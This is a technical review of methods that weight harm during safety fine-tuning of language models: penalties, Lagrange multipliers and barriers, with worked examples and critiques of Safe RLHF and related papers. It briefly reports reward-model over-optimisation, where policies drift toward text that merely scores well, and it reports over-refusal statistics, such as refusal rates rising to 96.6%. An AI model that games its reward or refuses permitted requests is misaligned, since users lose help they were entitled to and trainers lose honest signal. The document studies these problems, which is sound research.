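# Penalties, Lagrange multipliers and barriers for harmlessness constraints in language model fine-tuning

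## The constrained training problem and the weight placed on harm

Constrained fine-tuning adjusts a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a measure of its harmfulness at or below a set limit. It comes late in training, after the model has learned general language from a large body of text. Its mathematics comes from constrained optimisation, which studies problems of this form. Developers of chat assistants need a way to limit harm because the reply that serves a request most fully is sometimes also the most harmful.

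Three families of methods enforce the limit. A fixed penalty subtracts a constant multiple of the harm score from the helpfulness score. A Lagrange multiplier does the same, but the multiple rises while the model is over the limit and falls while it is under. A barrier adds a term that grows steeper as the model approaches the limit from the safe side. At each training step, all three methods apply a single weight to harm, and they differ in how they set that weight.

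### Preference fine-tuning

The usual starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example instructions and responses to produce the reference model, π_ref. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model r(x,y), learns to score each response y to prompt x so that preferred responses score higher. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce responses that score well. This model is called the policy, π, because it is a rule for choosing what to write. Its average reward over prompts and responses is J_R.

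Maximising J_R alone tends to go wrong. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy under enough pressure will drift towards text that scores well and that nobody wants. The objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the reference model:

J_R − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes it. Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective in *Lecture 10* of an online course on post-training. The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one concentrates probability on the highest-scoring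 responses. A real network only approximates this solution, but the formula describes the policy that training moves toward and is enough to solve small cases by hand.

The KL penalty is no longer universal. Lambert lists several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents that leave it out, including those for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models. Work on harmlessness constraints has mostly kept it.

### Why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

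*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, reported an early measurement of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In one task, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the better of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. Scorers trained mainly on one set of judgements did much worse than chance on the other. A scorer that had learned nothing about harm would get about half the pairs right, so accuracy well below half means that the scorer rewarded features that counted against a reply in the other dataset.

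Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, repeated the exercise with 54 reward models built on two families of small language model, training some on helpfulness data, some on harmlessness data and some on both. On XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution, the models trained only on harmlessness data preferred the refusal in 98.7% of the cases where refusing was right, but preferred the answer in only 5.8% of the cases where answering was right. Training on both kinds of data did not solve the problem. On average, the mixed models got right only 57% of the helpfulness judgements and 62% of the harmlessness judgements that at least one model trained on only one kind of data got right.

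These were small models, and Bai and colleagues found that larger scorers did better on both kinds of data at once and depended less on the mixture. Limited capacity may therefore explain some of the interference, but not all of it, because some requests are ambiguous in themselves. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model the same technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge in two wordings. The model answered one in full and refused the other, although in both cases the information was equally useful to a fireworks technician and to an attacker. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a reward equal to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe reply earns nothing however useful it is. This product has no separate limit for a developer to set, whereas the constrained approach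 keeps the two scores apart and puts a limit on one of them.

### The cost model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this separation into RLHF. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness independently, and as a result agreed with one another more often. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when a single overall preference covered both. The helpfulness judgements were used to train an ordinary reward model, and the harmlessness judgements to train a cost model, c(x,y), whose output is higher for more harmful responses.

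A ranking loss, the usual way to train a reward model, is not sufficient for a cost model. It depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every cost would leave it unchanged, and a limit on the average cost would then mean nothing. The scale needs a fixed point. Dai and colleagues got one by asking for a second kind of label. Annotators marked each response as harmful (s = +1) or harmless (s = −1), and a response counted as harmless only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response and y₂ the less harmful, the loss is

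−log σ(c(x,y₁) − c(x,y₂)) − log σ(s₁·c(x,y₁)) − log σ(s₂·c(x,y₂)),

averaged over the dataset, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The first term is the ranking loss: it is small when the more harmful response has the higher cost. The other two are small when harmful responses have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. Zero thereby becomes the line between safe and unsafe.

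The label terms can also be read as comparisons with an imagined borderline response whose cost is zero. The model then gives a response with cost +1 a probability of σ(1), about 73%, of being more harmful than the borderline one, and a probability of σ(2), about 88%, of being more harmful than a response with cost −1. The label term for a harmless response adds 0.31 to the loss if its cost is −1, and 1.31 if its cost has the wrong sign and is +1. The comparison and label terms can still conflict, and Pandit and colleagues argue that the many comparisons can outweigh the few labels and push a harmless response's cost above zero.

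### The limit, and what an average leaves out

With both scorers in hand, the training problem is

maximise J_R − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to J_C = E[c] − d ≤ 0.

E[c] is the policy's average cost and d is the limit. The margin m = −J_C is the distance left to the limit, so it is negative when the policy violates the constraint. A policy is feasible if its average cost is at or below d, and strictly feasible if it is below d. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same problem, but applies the trade-off during text generation and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

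Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They judged that reinforcement learning could not readily guarantee this, so they limited the mean cost instead. Requiring only a mean of zero would be weak, since a policy could meet it with half its replies at +1 and half at −1. They therefore included a separate parameter, d, which they described in the slides for their conference talk, *Safe RLHF* (2024), as a way "to overshoot the constraint". They used a limit of 0 in their first round of training and −3 in the next two.

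A lower limit helps, but it still constrains only the average cost, not the cost of each reply. Suppose the limit is −0.8 and harmful replies cost +1. If harmless replies cost −1, at most 10% of replies can be harmful. If the harmless replies are so bland that they cost −4, the same limit lets 64% of replies be harmful, because the very low costs offset the high ones in the average.

One alternative is to limit the share of bad cases. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) does this for a related quantity, how much less likely fine-tuning makes a known safe response than it was under the reference model. Its main experiments allow at most 5% of safety examples to exceed a degradation threshold of 0.1. The paper also proves that a limit on the mean cannot serve the same purpose, using a case where degradation is zero on most examples and large on the rest. If degradation is 2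 on 5% of examples and zero elsewhere, for instance, the mean is only 0.1, but those 5% are far above any threshold near 1.

A limit on the share of responses that violate a harm threshold is hard to train against directly, because the count of violations jumps when a response crosses the threshold and gradient-based training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a smooth upper bound, which makes the limit stricter. The count also ignores severity. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Every Sample Counts* that the failures within the tolerated share can be arbitrarily bad.

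The strictest version applies the limit to every response. Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, note that meeting it guarantees meeting the average limit, but not the reverse, and that it is hard to achieve in practice. A language model's usual output layer gives every possible string some probability above zero, so if any harmful string exists, no model with that layer can strictly meet the limit. Pandit and colleagues add that focusing on the single worst response makes training brittle.

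As a practical compromise, Hounie and colleagues set a separate limit for each prompt in the training data. In their safety experiment, on a Llama model with seven billion parameters, they required the probability of a refusal to be high on every harmful prompt and low on every harmless one. The average violation among the worst 5% of test cases was 0.09 with separate limits, 0.31 with one limit on the average across prompts, and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. In a different task, ranking search passages, neither a stricter average limit nor a larger penalty removed the worst violations. The safety experiment constrained the probability of a refusal rather than a learned cost, so its numbers do not transfer directly to the Safe RLHF setting, but it seems generally true that one weight for all prompts is too large for the easy ones and too small for the hard ones.

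Papers still commonly constrain average harm across prompts, because it can be estimated from a batch of sampled responses and needs only one weight. Comparisons of penalties, multipliers and barriers therefore mostly test how well each method keeps this average within a limit. A policy that meets the limit may still fail badly on some prompts.

### Rules for the weight on harm

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps along a gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. For every method here the step has the form

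∇J_R − w·∇J_C,

with the gradient of the KL penalty deducted as well, in the same way each time. What differs is w, the weight on harm. In practice a sampled response enters the update with the combined score r − w·c, and the policy makes it more or less likely accordingly.

Differentiating each objective gives its rule for the weight w. A fixed penalty subtracts w₀·J_C from the objective, so w is the constant w₀. The rectified penalty of Pandit and colleagues subtracts w₀·max(J_C, 0), so w is zero below the limit and w₀ above it. The Lagrangian method subtracts λ·J_C, so w is λ, and training maximises the objective over the policy while minimising it over λ ≥ 0. The derivative with respect to λ is −J_C, so minimising raises λ while the policy violates the limit and lowers it otherwise. A logarithmic barrier adds μ·log(m), where m = −J_C is the margin. The gradient of this term is −(μ/m)·∇J_C,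 so w is μ/m.

| Method | Weight w | With margin to spare | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | w₀ | w₀ | w₀ |
| Rectified penalty | w₀ if J_C > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | w₀ |
| Lagrange multiplier | λ, where λ ← max(0, λ + η·J_C) after each step | falls step by step | rises step by step |
| Logarithmic barrier | μ/m | grows as the margin shrinks | undefined |
| Relaxed barrier | μ/max(m, s) | as above, up to a ceiling of μ/s | μ/s |

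*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the multiplier rule, with step size η, as standard. In their variant, Dai and colleagues updated the logarithm of λ to keep λ positive and estimated J_C from a moving average of recent costs. They also divided the whole policy update by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier would not make the update large. Cost is still weighted λ times as heavily as reward.

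Dhillon and colleagues used the relaxed barrier, which replaces the logarithm with a straight line wherever the margin is smaller than s, a small number they set to μ². Without this change, barrier training could not start from a model that breaks the limit, as most models do before safety training. Their set-up also differs in using rewards for harmlessness, with a minimum instead of a maximum, and in optimising the ordinary supervised loss on example responses, with no KL penalty. Neither difference affects the rule for the weight.

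The rules also differ in what information about the policy they use to set the weight on harm. A fixed penalty uses none, and a rectified penalty uses only which side of the limit the policy is on. The barrier's weight depends on the size of the current margin. The multiplier λ depends on the past, because it is a running total of violations minus any spare margin. Two policies with the same average cost can therefore face very different weights if their training histories differ. Much of what people praise and criticise in each method comes from these differences.

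The table omits some methods. Hounie and colleagues keep a separate multiplier for each training example. Entesari and Fazlyab recompute the weight at every step from the two gradients. They choose the smallest correction that keeps the constraint from worsening too fast, and apply none if the uncorrected step is already acceptable.

### A two-reply example

The smallest example with all these parts has one prompt and two possible replies. The cautious reply has reward 0 and cost −1, and the risky reply has reward 2 and cost +1. The reference model chooses each half the time, β is 1 and the limit d is −0.8. An even split is a fair starting point because the responses of Alpaca-7B, the model Dai and colleagues began with, fell almost equally on either side of the zero line.

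Let p be the probability of the risky reply. The average reward is 2p and the average cost is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The constraint 2p − 1 ≤ −0.8 gives p ≤ 0.10, so the policy may give the risky reply at most one time in ten.

Without the constraint, the exact solution above multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(0) = 1 for the cautious reply and exp(2) ≈ 7.39 for the risky one. Rescaling gives p = 7.39/8.39, so fine-tuning raises the probability of the risky reply from 0.5 to about 0.88, with an average cost of about 0.76.

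Any weight w on harm replaces each reward by r − w·c. The cautious reply then scores w and the risky one 2 − w, and the odds satisfy

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2 − 2w.

To land exactly on the limit, p has to be 0.10, the odds 1 to 9 and the left-hand side −ln 9. Solving for w gives the multiplier at the constrained optimum:

λ* = 1 + ½ ln 9 ≈ 2.10.

At that weight the cautious reply scores 2.10 and the risky one −0.10. The average reward falls from 1.76 without the constraint to 0.20 with it, and the limit itself causes this drop, whatever method is used to enforce it. λ* also gives the rate at which the best attainable value of the objective rises as the limit is relaxed. Relaxing the limit by 0.01, from −0.80 to −0.79, raises that value by about 0.021.

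λ* is unknown when training starts, and the methods weight harm differently for the same policy. At the reference model, p is 0.5 and the margin is −0.8. Both penalties apply the developer's chosen weight, w₀. The multiplier method applies its initial value and then increases it by 0.8η. The plain barrier is undefined, while a relaxed barrier with μ = 0.1 and s = 0.01 applies its maximum weight of 10. If training overshoots and p falls to 0.05, the margin becomes 0.1. The fixed penalty then still applies w₀, the rectified penalty applies no weight, the multiplier decreases by 0.1η, and the barrier's weight falls to 1.

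In this example, the KL penalty not only guards against drift but also lets a fixed weight single out the 10% rate of risky replies that the limit allows. For general β the optimal multiplier is 1 + (β/2)·ln 9, which approaches 1 as β shrinks to zero. Without a KL penalty, a weight of 1 gives the two replies equal scores, so it doesn't single out any rate. Any smaller fixed weight makes the policy choose the risky reply every time, and any larger one makes it choose the cautious reply every time. A fixed weight is therefore likely to be much harder to set in the newer recipes that have no KL penalty, at least when the choice is as stark as this one.

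### Complementary slackness

The value of λ* depends on whether the limit changes the optimal policy. In the example, the unconstrained policy has an average cost of about 0.76. If the limit were 0.8 instead of −0.8, that policy would already satisfy it, so there would be no reason to give up any reward, and the right weight on harm would be zero.

This is an instance of complementary slackness, the condition that λ* times the margin equals zero at the constrained optimum. Harm can therefore have a positive weight only if the policy is exactly at the limit, with no margin left. If training still penalizes harm when the policy has margin left, the policy gives up more helpfulness than the limit requires.

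The rules in the table meet this condition to different degrees. A fixed penalty generally does not, because it keeps penalizing harm below the limit. The weight of a rectified penalty jumps from zero to w₀ at the limit, and if w₀ is larger than λ*, the weight that the optimum requires lies between those two values. A multiplier meets the condition only once it settles, because λ keeps falling while harm is below the limit and can stop only at zero or when harm is at the limit. For a barrier, weight times margin equals μ at every feasible point outside the relaxed zone, so the condition fails by exactly μ, and this error disappears as the developer reduces μ during training. Dhillon and colleagues consider this the main advantage of barriers, since the weight is approximately right by construction and does not have to be learned during training.

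The constrained problem is well behaved when the variables are the policy's probabilities. J_R and J_C are linear, the KL penalty is convex, and if some policy is strictly feasible, a λ* exists that leads to the optimum. But training adjusts billions of parameters that determine those probabilities in a complicated way, and the guarantees no longer hold when the variables are the parameters. Dhillon and colleagues concede this for barriers, and Hounie and colleagues make the same point about multipliers.

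## The case for a fixed penalty

A multiplier that works as intended settles at a constant value, λ*. The basic argument for a fixed penalty is that a developer could use that constant from the start. In the two-reply example, λ* is about 2.10, and training with a fixed weight of 2.10 leads to the same policy as training with a multiplier that converges to it. The fixed penalty has no second learning loop or second step size to tune, and its weight on harm cannot swing up and down. Pandit and colleagues add that the guarantees for multiplier methods hold only on average over training, and that averaging the parameters of a large model is impractical.

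The simplest version is ordinary RLHF on the weighted sum r − w₀·c. Choosing w₀ is difficult. In the example, weights of 1, 2 and 5 give the risky reply a probability of 0.50, 0.12 and 0.0003, and the limit is 0.10. A weight of 2 narrowly breaks the limit. A weight of 5 meets it but leaves an average reward of 0.0007, when 0.20 was possible within the limit. To meet the limit and keep at least half of that 0.20, the developer has to pick a weight between 2.10 and 2.47. The width of this range is proportional to β. At β = 0.1, the KL strength that Dai and colleagues used, the range runs from about 1.11 to 1.15.

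A suitable weight is probably easier to find in real training, because different prompts switch from the risky reply to the cautious one at different weights, so the average cost changes more gradually. But the developer still has to search for the weight, and each attempt is a full training run. Pandit and colleagues report 232 to 240 GPU-hours for one training cycle of their seven-billion-parameter model.

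### The test of seven weights

Dai and colleagues ran such a search in 2023, and it is the main early evidence against plain weighted sums. They trained models with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare each model's replies with those of Alpaca-7B, the starting model. The two lowest weights favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still improved on Alpaca-7B less than an adaptive multiplier did.

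This last result is a little puzzling, since in theory some constant should do as well as the multiplier. The search may have missed it, as it tried no weights between 2 and 5. Or the runs may have differed in more than the rule for the weight. In the adaptive run, Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty between reward and cost before dividing the update by 1 + λ. By their formulas, the KL penalty relative to the reward is then β(1 + λ)/2, so it grew whenever the multiplier did. Their formula for the fixed-weight runs has no such adjustment. If β stayed the same, a weight of 100 would have made the KL penalty tiny by comparison, leaving little to stop the model from drifting into text that merely scores well. Dai and colleagues favour a third explanation, that changing the balance during training helps. Seven runs on one small model aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

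### Fixed constants in recent recipes

Developers have continued to use fixed constants, though often not in a plain sum. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of safety classifiers for the Qwen language models, compares two rewards for training a four-billion-parameter model. The first was 1 for a reply the classifier labeled safe and 0 for any other. The second was a helpfulness score, capped at −10 for an unsafe reply and at −5 for a refusal.

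With the safety-only reward, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% when it answered without a separate reasoning stage. With the capped reward, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, while the share of replies that WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, labeled safe rose from 64.7% to 98.1%. A larger Qwen model labeled fewer replies safe, but its share also rose, from 47.5% to 86.5%.

Under the cap, an unsafe reply can never score above −10, however helpful it is, whereas in a weighted sum enough helpfulness can offset the penalty. The constants mostly serve to rank unsafe replies below refusals and refusals below ordinary answers, and a ranking is much easier to choose than a weight between 2.10 and 2.47. The sizes of the constants still matter when the model can't reliably predict whether a reply will count as unsafe.

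Yuan and colleagues describe OpenAI's reward for GPT-5, which multiplies helpfulness h by safety s and so has no constant for the developer to tune. A small gain in safety raises the reward h/s times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness, so the weight on safety rises as a reply gets less safe. For a reply with h = 0.8, the two count equally when s is 0.8, but safety counts four times as much when s is 0.2. Yuan and colleagues tested this reward against refusal training but not against a weighted sum, so their results don't show which way of combining the scores is better.

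Academic recipes vary too. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) awards fixed points. A safe answer to a harmful prompt earns up to 1.5, while an answer to a merely sensitive prompt earns up to 0.5 for safety plus 1 for not refusing. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) avoids the trade-off within a single prompt by scoring harmful prompts only on safety and harmless ones only on task performance. This balanced safety and refusals better than using one preference score for all prompts, but it requires someone to sort the prompts in advance, which is hard for requests like the pyrotechnics question.

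The policy can still oscillate when the penalty weight is fixed. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains models that handle both images and text, using a weighted sum with separate terms for safety and for refusing harmless requests. In early experiments with roughly equal weights, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The remedy was to make the safety weight much larger. The two-reply example suggests why this could happen. When the two replies have nearly equal scores and the KL penalty is weak, a small disturbance can tip the policy from one to the other.

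### The rectified penalty

The rectified penalty, w₀·max(J_C, 0), keeps the constant but applies it only while the policy is over the limit. In practice, Pandit and colleagues compute the average cost of each batch of responses and include the cost gradient in the update only if that average is above d.

In the two-reply example, this removes most of the difficulty of choosing the weight. Below the limit, the reward pulls the policy towards the risky reply. Above it, any w₀ greater than 2.10 pulls the policy back. The optimum is p = 0.10 exactly, whether w₀ is 3 or 300. (With a weight below 2.10, the result is the same as for the plain sum.)

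The rectified penalty also works without a KL penalty, whereas a plain sum can then only produce a policy that gives the same reply every time. Raising p by a small amount δ adds 2δ to the reward and, above the limit, 2w₀δ to the penalty, so any weight w₀ above 1 holds the policy at 0.10. That could make the rectified penalty attractive for newer training recipes that have dropped the KL penalty. Real training takes steps of finite size, though, so the policy will tend to jump back and forth across the limit, with larger jumps as w₀ grows.

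### How large the weight has to be

The example illustrates a classical result on exact penalties, which give the same optimum as the constrained problem at some finite weight. As *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026) recounts, a sufficient threshold for that weight is the largest absolute value among the Lagrange multipliers at the solution, which is λ* when there is one constraint.

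In a convex problem, by the definition of λ*, no policy scores higher than the constrained optimum on the objective minus λ*·J_C. If a policy exceeds the limit by v and the penalty is w₀·v instead of λ*·v, its score is at least (w₀ − λ*)·v below the constrained optimum's. So when w₀ is above λ*, any policy that exceeds the limit scores lower than the constrained optimum.

The classical result can fail outside convex problems. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026), which applies related mathematics to compressing models, notes that a finite threshold usually requires extra conditions, and that discrete problems require more. Fine-tuning is not convex in the network's parameters, so the classical result is a reason for optimism about rectified penalties but not a guarantee.

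Pandit and colleagues prove a different result that does not involve λ* (Theorem 4.1). Suppose every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, π̂ is the best policy for the penalized objective, and π* is the best policy that meets the limit. Then π̂ has at least as much average reward as π*, and if w₀ ≥ R_max/ε, the average cost of π̂ is at most d + ε.

For the first part, π* incurs no penalty, so its penalized score equals its reward. π̂ scores at least as high even after any penalty, so its reward is at least as high too. The proof of the second part is by contradiction. If π̂ exceeded the limit by more than ε, its score would be below R_max − w₀·ε, which is at most zero. But π* scores at least zero, so π̂ could not have the highest score.

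The last step assumes that π* has a non-negative average reward, which the theorem's conditions don't guarantee. Suppose R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, so the theorem's weight is 10. Let the safe reply have reward −1 and a cost exactly at the limit, and let the unsafe one have reward +1 and a cost 0.15 above it. Their penalized scores are −1 and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The policy with the highest penalized score therefore always gives the unsafe reply and exceeds the limit by 0.15, more than ε. A weight of 2·R_max/ε is enough to fix this, since π* scores at least −R_max. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty, which Pandit and colleagues used in training.

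A bigger problem is that the bound is uninformative at realistic weights. Pandit and colleagues trained with w₀ = 20 and clipped scores at 50. With R_max = 50, even the original constant gives an ε of 2.5. Their cost model's output always lies between 0 and 1, so no policy could exceed a limit in that range by more than 1. For the bound to guarantee an excess of at most 0.05, the weight would have to be 1,000, or 2,000 with the corrected constant. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they use a moderate weight in practice.

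The theorem also doesn't favour penalties over multipliers as clearly as they suggest. It describes the global optimum of the penalized objective, which training may never reach. The multiplier results they criticise concern what a training procedure attains, which is harder to prove. And "certifiable" in their method's name applies only to the average of a learned cost, not to actual harm.

### Choosing the weight in practice

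Pandit and colleagues chose the weight by comparing a run whose weight varied between 3 and 10 with one whose weight stayed at 30. They tested both on ordinary prompts and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. With the lower weights, nearly half of the previously unsafe jailbreak responses moved below a cost of 0.5, the threshold they set between safe and unsafe, but many stayed above it. With a weight of 30, every response fell below the threshold, but many that were safe and potentially useful lost much of their reward. The runs differed in both the size of the weight and whether it varied.

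The loss of helpfulness at a weight of 30 is surprising. According to exact-penalty theory, once the weight is above λ*, raising it further should not reduce helpfulness, because the penalty is zero once the average cost falls to the limit. Overshooting is one explanation, since a single step at a high weight can push the average cost well below the limit.

Another possible explanation for the loss is the paper's thresholds, which are listed as −0.4 and −0.5 for a cost that is never below zero. Under the paper's definition, no policy could meet such a limit, so the penalty would never switch off. The method would then be a plain weighted sum with a large weight, which would produce this loss. The minus signs may only be a carry-over from Safe RLHF, where the same entries would mean limits of 0.4 and 0.5. Until this is resolved, it isn't clear whether the experiments tested a rectified penalty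 at all.

### The comparison with Safe RLHF

Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts, including some jailbreaks. On helpfulness, the new model won 602 comparisons, lost 503 and tied 67. Pandit and colleagues count each tie as half a win and report a win rate of 0.544, though these counts give 0.542. On harmlessness, the new model won 677, lost 455 and tied 40, a win rate of 0.595. Its harmlessness lead over P-SACPO, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, was much smaller, with a win rate of 0.513 and 948 ties.

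These win rates alone don't establish that the penalty is better than the multiplier, because Pandit and colleagues also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with their own classifier, which flagged far fewer harmless replies. To separate the two changes, they trained policies with each combination of cost model and weight rule. Human evaluators then judged one response per prompt, using prompts from the researchers' test data and the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreaks.

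| Cost model | Rule for the weight | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Rectified penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The best evidence for the rectified penalty comes from JailbreakBench, where changing only the weight rule raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and by 20.5 with the new one. The first gain is about twice its standard error and could partly be chance, but the second is too large for that.

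The second gap, however, depends on how well the multiplier suited the new cost model. Safe RLHF's costs have no fixed range, while the new ones run from 0 to 1, so the multiplier probably has to climb much higher to have the same effect, whereas the fixed penalty starts at 20. A multiplier with settings chosen for the old scale would look worse than it is. The experiment also doesn't include a plain weighted sum with the same weight, so it can't show whether the gain comes from switching the penalty off below the limit or just from using a large constant.

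### Penalizing each unsafe response

A rectified penalty on the average still lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. Pandit and colleagues apply the penalty to individual responses only after training, when the model generates text. They sample ten responses and return the one with the highest r − w₀·max(c − d, 0). The guarantee is more meaningful here because a program can check all ten candidates and find the true maximum. If any candidate is within the limit, the selected response can exceed the limit by at most its reward advantage over that candidate, divided by w₀. With a weight of 20 and an advantage of 4, the excess is at most 0.2.

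Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, penalize each unsafe response during training. When the penalty is on the average cost, very safe responses can offset unsafe ones, which they call "safety compensation". To prevent this, they penalize the average of max(c, 0) instead, where c is a response's cost and is positive only if the response is unsafe. In each batch, safe responses train the model on reward alone, and unsafe ones on reward minus weighted cost. Pushing a response's cost below zero gains nothing, so the model has less reason to become bland.

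This method raises the weight after every batch in proportion to the average of max(c, 0), never lowers it, and stops at a cap, so the weight is not strictly constant. Peng and colleagues avoid an ordinary multiplier because no policy can be strictly feasible when every response must be safe, so a finite λ* may not exist. The two-reply example shows this. The penalty now applies only to the risky reply, so the log-odds are 2 − w, and p approaches zero as w rises but never reaches it. A weight of 4.20 gives the 10% rate from before, and a weight of 15 gives about two in a million.

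The idea was tested on two small models, both with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The weight was capped at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama 3.2-3B.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified Policy Optimization | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
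| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Rectified Policy Optimization | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the first Safe RLHF row, the average cost is 12.5 below the limit of zero, but the cost model rates more than 9% of responses unsafe. A separate experiment by Peng and colleagues shows how this can happen. They chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the limit on average, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Across five random seeds, Safe RLHF made little further progress on these prompts, while the per-response penalty kept reducing the number of unsafe responses.

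The scores in the fifth column come from the same cost model used to train the policies, which probably makes both methods look better than they are. GPT-4o gave much lower figures but the same order. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification alone, but it doesn't isolate that change. For Alpaca-7B, they compared their own run with a model trained and released by Dai and colleagues. For Llama, they trained both models but used a policy learning rate 2.5 times as high for their own method, so some of the gap may come from faster training.

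## The case for an adaptive Lagrange multiplier

With an adaptive Lagrange multiplier, the developer sets a limit on harm and the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight during training to try to meet it, so the developer doesn't have to pick a fixed weight and find out afterwards how much harm it allows.

The limit is easier to choose than the weight because people can judge what it means. On the cost scale of Safe RLHF, for example, zero is the line between harmless and harmful. The limit also stays valid when other parts of the set-up change. Suppose the developer in the two-reply example retrains the reward model, and the risky reply's reward rises from 2 to 4. The weight needed to hold this reply to 10% then rises from 2.10 to 3.10, and under the old weight the policy would give the risky reply 45% of the time. If the developer had set a limit of −0.8 instead, the multiplier would rise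 until the policy met the limit, and the developer would not have to change anything.

Dai and colleagues argued this in 2023, objecting that hand-set weights are hard to transfer quickly between applications. *SafeDojo* (2026), on training robot control models, raises the same objection to fixed weights. The argument only works if the cost model has a meaningful zero. A scorer that Dai and colleagues trained on harmlessness comparisons alone matched the human safety labels 55.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Their first-round cost model, which also learned from the labels, matched them 95.6% of the time.

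Two papers brought this approach to RLHF, both as preprints in 2023 and then at the ICLR conference in 2024. Dai and colleagues describe Safe RLHF as the first combination of RLHF with safe reinforcement learning, an older field that trains agents under constraints. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses multipliers to stop a model from optimizing a reward past the point where it is useful. Adaptive weights are older than both papers. As Moskovitz and colleagues point out, a common RLHF recipe from 2019 raises the KL coefficient when the policy drifts beyond a target distance and lowers it otherwise, so the coefficient behaves like a Lagrange multiplier.

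### The policy update in Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. At every step, the policy generates two responses to each prompt in a batch. Each response receives one score from the reward model and one from the cost model, both applied at its last token.

PPO then estimates an advantage for each token, meaning how much better things turned out than expected at that point in the response. Dai and colleagues estimate two advantages, A_r for reward and A_c for cost. Keeping them apart makes sense because λ keeps changing. A single estimate for r − λc would go out of date whenever λ moved, whereas the separate estimates don't depend on λ directly. The policy update uses the combination

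(A_r − λ·A_c) / (1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the update from growing with λ and turns the weights on reward and cost into shares that add up to one. At λ = 1, reward and cost each get half. At λ = 4, cost gets 80% and reward 20%. The practice comes from safe reinforcement learning, and the code in Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods* divides the combined advantage the same way.

The division is also why Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty, which would shrink as λ grew if it belonged only to the reward. In their October 2023 version, reward and cost each carry half. Writing L for the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, the combined score of a response is

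(r − λc)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)·L.

The KL term no longer depends on λ, so its weight stays constant while the balance between reward and cost shifts. The conference version puts the full β in both places, which gives β·L instead of (β/2)·L. Both versions list β as 0.1, so it isn't clear from the papers which KL weight the experiments used.

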